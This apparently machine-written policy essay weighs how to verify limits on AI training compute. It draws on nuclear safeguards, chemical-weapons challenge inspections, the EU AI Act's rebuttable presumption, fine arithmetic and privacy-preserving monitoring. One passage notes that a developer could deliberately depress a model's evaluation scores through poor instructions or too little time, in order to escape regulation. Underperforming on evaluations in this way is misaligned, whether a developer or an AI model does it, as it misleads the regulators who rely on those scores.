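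Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of another to resolve suspicions that routine visits cannot. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one instead of launching air strikes in April 2018. When the paper appeared, the convention had been in force for more than 20 years and no state had ever made such a request. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) recalls that members asked the staff to maintain "a high standard of readiness" for one. An inspection that begins only after one government publicly accuses another may stay unused, so a training agreement would do better to let its own inspectors respond to an alarm.

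### Quantities and deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designs its inspections around a "significant quantity" and a timeliness goal. A significant quantity is roughly enough material to make a bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should detect that this much is missing: one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or a reactor before it could be used in a bomb.

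These deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. A training agreement could set a quantity, such as 10^25 operations, and calculate the deadline from the size of the site. For the hall of 20,000 chips, the deadline would be about 14 days. But stolen plutonium still has to be made into a weapon, whereas a model is usable almost as soon as training ends, so the deadline would have to run from the start of training.

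The nuclear quantities also depend on physics and change very little, but a compute quantity would have to fall as training became more efficient, and the deadline for each site would get proportionally shorter.

The agency's way of reaching a conclusion may be more useful than its numbers. Under its standard agreements, its board can report a state when inspectors cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, without having to prove that the state was building a bomb. In the benchmark case, a verifier could likewise report that 2.1 × 10^24 operations remained unexplained. The operator would face consequences for failing to account for its chips, and no one would have to decide what its engineers intended.

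### Contesting the EU's presumption

The EU AI Act's presumption concerns a model's capabilities, not its developer's purpose. When notifying the European Commission under Article 52, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer must substantiate the argument, and if the argument fails, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

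Suppose a company passes 10^25 FLOP and says it was only running a benchmark. If it was testing an existing model on a set of questions, it can dispute the total, because the Commission does not count evaluations as training compute. If it trained a throwaway model on random numbers, it can show that the model performs badly on every task, but if the model turns out to be capable, the engineers' innocent purpose is not a defence.

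Capability is easier to test than purpose. But although companies normally want high scores to impress customers, a developer using the rebuttal to leave the systemic-risk class wants low ones, and can get them by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. The Commission would have to repeat the important tests itself, or at least check how hard the developer had tried to get high scores.

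### When a penalty deters

Even a perfect legal test achieves little if violators can afford to lose. A company that cares only about money will comply when:

chance of a penalty × penalty > gain from violating

Suppose a hidden run is worth $100 million to a company. Within a day, the power-meter test caught 87% of the simulated runs that used the best disguise. The chance of a penalty is that 87% multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to a penalty, which the table takes from the invented example of 100 alarms. The table's last column assumes that the regulator can also take away the gain, for instance by making the company delete the model.

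| Response | Chance of a penalty | Fine needed | Fine needed if the company also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 87% | $115 million | $15 million |
| Presumption with rebuttal | 65% | $153 million | $53 million |
| Inference from conduct | 35% | $287 million | $187 million |

Requiring less proof can therefore substitute for a larger fine. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which alone would deter a gain of at most $870,000 even in the first row. Making the company delete the model would help more than most fines, but only if the regulator could be sure that no copies remained.

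Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, because a company gains less by complying if it may be fined anyway. If a compliant company had a 5% chance of the same fine under the presumption, violating would add only 60 percentage points to its risk of being fined, and the fine would have to rise from $153 million to about $166 million to deter violations equally well.

Fines are less effective against small lies. deVadoss studies a company that must declare how often its AI system will face different kinds of situation, and pays a larger fine the further its declaration is from the truth. The gain from a slight lie is proportional to its size, but the fine grows with the square of its size, so a small enough lie is always profitable. For example, if a lie of size *x* earns 10*x* and costs 100*x*^2, the most profitable lie is 0.05. Doubling the fine halves that to 0.025, and no increase in the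 fine reduces it to zero.

A regulator could avoid this by imposing a large fixed fine for any inaccuracy, but that would also punish honest companies for their errors. deVadoss concludes that a regulator should decide how much inaccuracy it can tolerate and set the penalty accordingly. The same reasoning would apply to compute reports if the fine grew with the size of the error.

### Where to set the alarm

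A more sensitive alarm catches more violations and troubles more honest operators. How sensitive it should be depends on what happens next. For a single case, the verifier should act when:

probability of a violation > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a miss)

If needlessly inspecting an honest operator costs $1 million and missing a violation costs $50 million, a regulator should inspect whenever the probability of a violation exceeds about 2%. If a wrongful penalty costs $20 million, the regulator should penalize only when that probability exceeds about 29%. Courts usually demand much more certainty. To justify waiting for 95%, a wrongful penalty would have to be 19 times as bad as a missed violation.

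The same costs determine the best setting for a whole system. Suppose verifiers monitor 1,000 sites, 10 of which violate the rules, and can choose among three settings.

| Setting | Violations caught | False alarms | Cost if alarms lead to inspections | Cost if alarms lead to penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 99 | $149 million | $2,030 million |
| Medium | 7 | 10 | $160 million | $350 million |
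| Strict | 4 | 1 | $301 million | $320 million |

The sensitive setting works best for inspections, and the strict one for penalties. An agreement that uses a single alarm threshold for both will get at least one of them wrong, so it should set a low threshold for opening an inspection and a much higher one for a finding of intent.

The answer changes if a missed violation could be catastrophic. If each miss costs $1 billion, the sensitive setting is the cheapest even for penalties, at about $3 billion compared with $3.2 billion and $6 billion for the other settings. People who favour strict liability and people who favour proof of intent may disagree largely because they expect different amounts of harm from a missed run. Someone who believes that one hidden run could cause a disaster will accept many wrongful penalties to prevent it.

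### Assurance and secrecy

Inspecting an operator on slight suspicion does little harm only if inspectors learn little besides whether the operator complied. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that the main obstacle to verifying limits on AI is keeping inspectors from learning more than that.

The article begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. If 50 tremors a year had been ambiguous and inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven inspections would have had a 14% chance of reaching any one hidden test, and three would have had a 6% chance. The two governments could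 not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

The article's AI example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that requires both to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. A rival government could use the same information to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

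A data centre is visible, like a missile silo, but has many uses, like a fermenter. The article takes these two older cases from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so other countries can watch them from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines it may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

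Better technology does not simply remove the conflict, because AI systems that detect a forbidden run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from it. A government that stores the data can also analyse it again later with better systems. Restricting what monitors see leaves more uncertainty about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that a monitor can check a claim without seeing the information behind it. *How to Catch a GPU* lists several ways to do this, including proof-of-training protocols like Shavit's, in which trusted offline machines repeat parts of a run. A chip could also sign a statement that a job stayed below the limit, without revealing the data or the weights. A yes-or-no answer once a month reveals at most 12 bits of information a year, whereas a fast probe on a power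 cable records millions of readings a second.

The article accepts that such methods are promising and proposes a standard for them, which it calls filterability. Under this standard, operators should be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, and the technology itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government "remains conjecture". Even a series of simple answers could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data.

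How often the answers come also matters for enforcement. With monthly answers, the 100,000-chip cluster could perform 10^26 operations before the first one. Daily answers would reduce this to 3.5 × 10^24 but reveal the timing of the laboratory's work much more clearly.

Random sampling can limit what monitors see. In deVadoss's "sealed audit", the auditor secretly chooses a random sample in advance and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, so the sample can't be changed later. The operator cannot behave better on the sample because it learns what was chosen only afterwards. As with Shavit's chip inspections, a small random sample would probably reveal a common violation, and the rest of the records could stay sealed. But someone independent still has to judge the samples, and deVadoss tested the idea only on synthetic data.

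An operator that refuses any disclosure has one other way to reassure a verifier, which is to switch off its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a scheme in which the operator does this where doubt remains, and the verifier continuously confirms that the chips stay off. This reveals almost nothing about the operator's work, but idle chips are expensive, so the operator has a strong reason to develop better methods of proof.

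The operator in the benchmark case might be able to clear itself with a fairly small disclosure. A detailed report of its test would reveal its cluster's training speed and bottlenecks, which are among the secrets the article is meant to protect. The operator could instead prove that the training data consisted of random numbers from a public generator. No useful model can come from such data, so the verifier would not need to know the speed or check that the operator had deleted the weights. But the proof would have to come from the chips' own tamper-resistant records, which do not yet exist.
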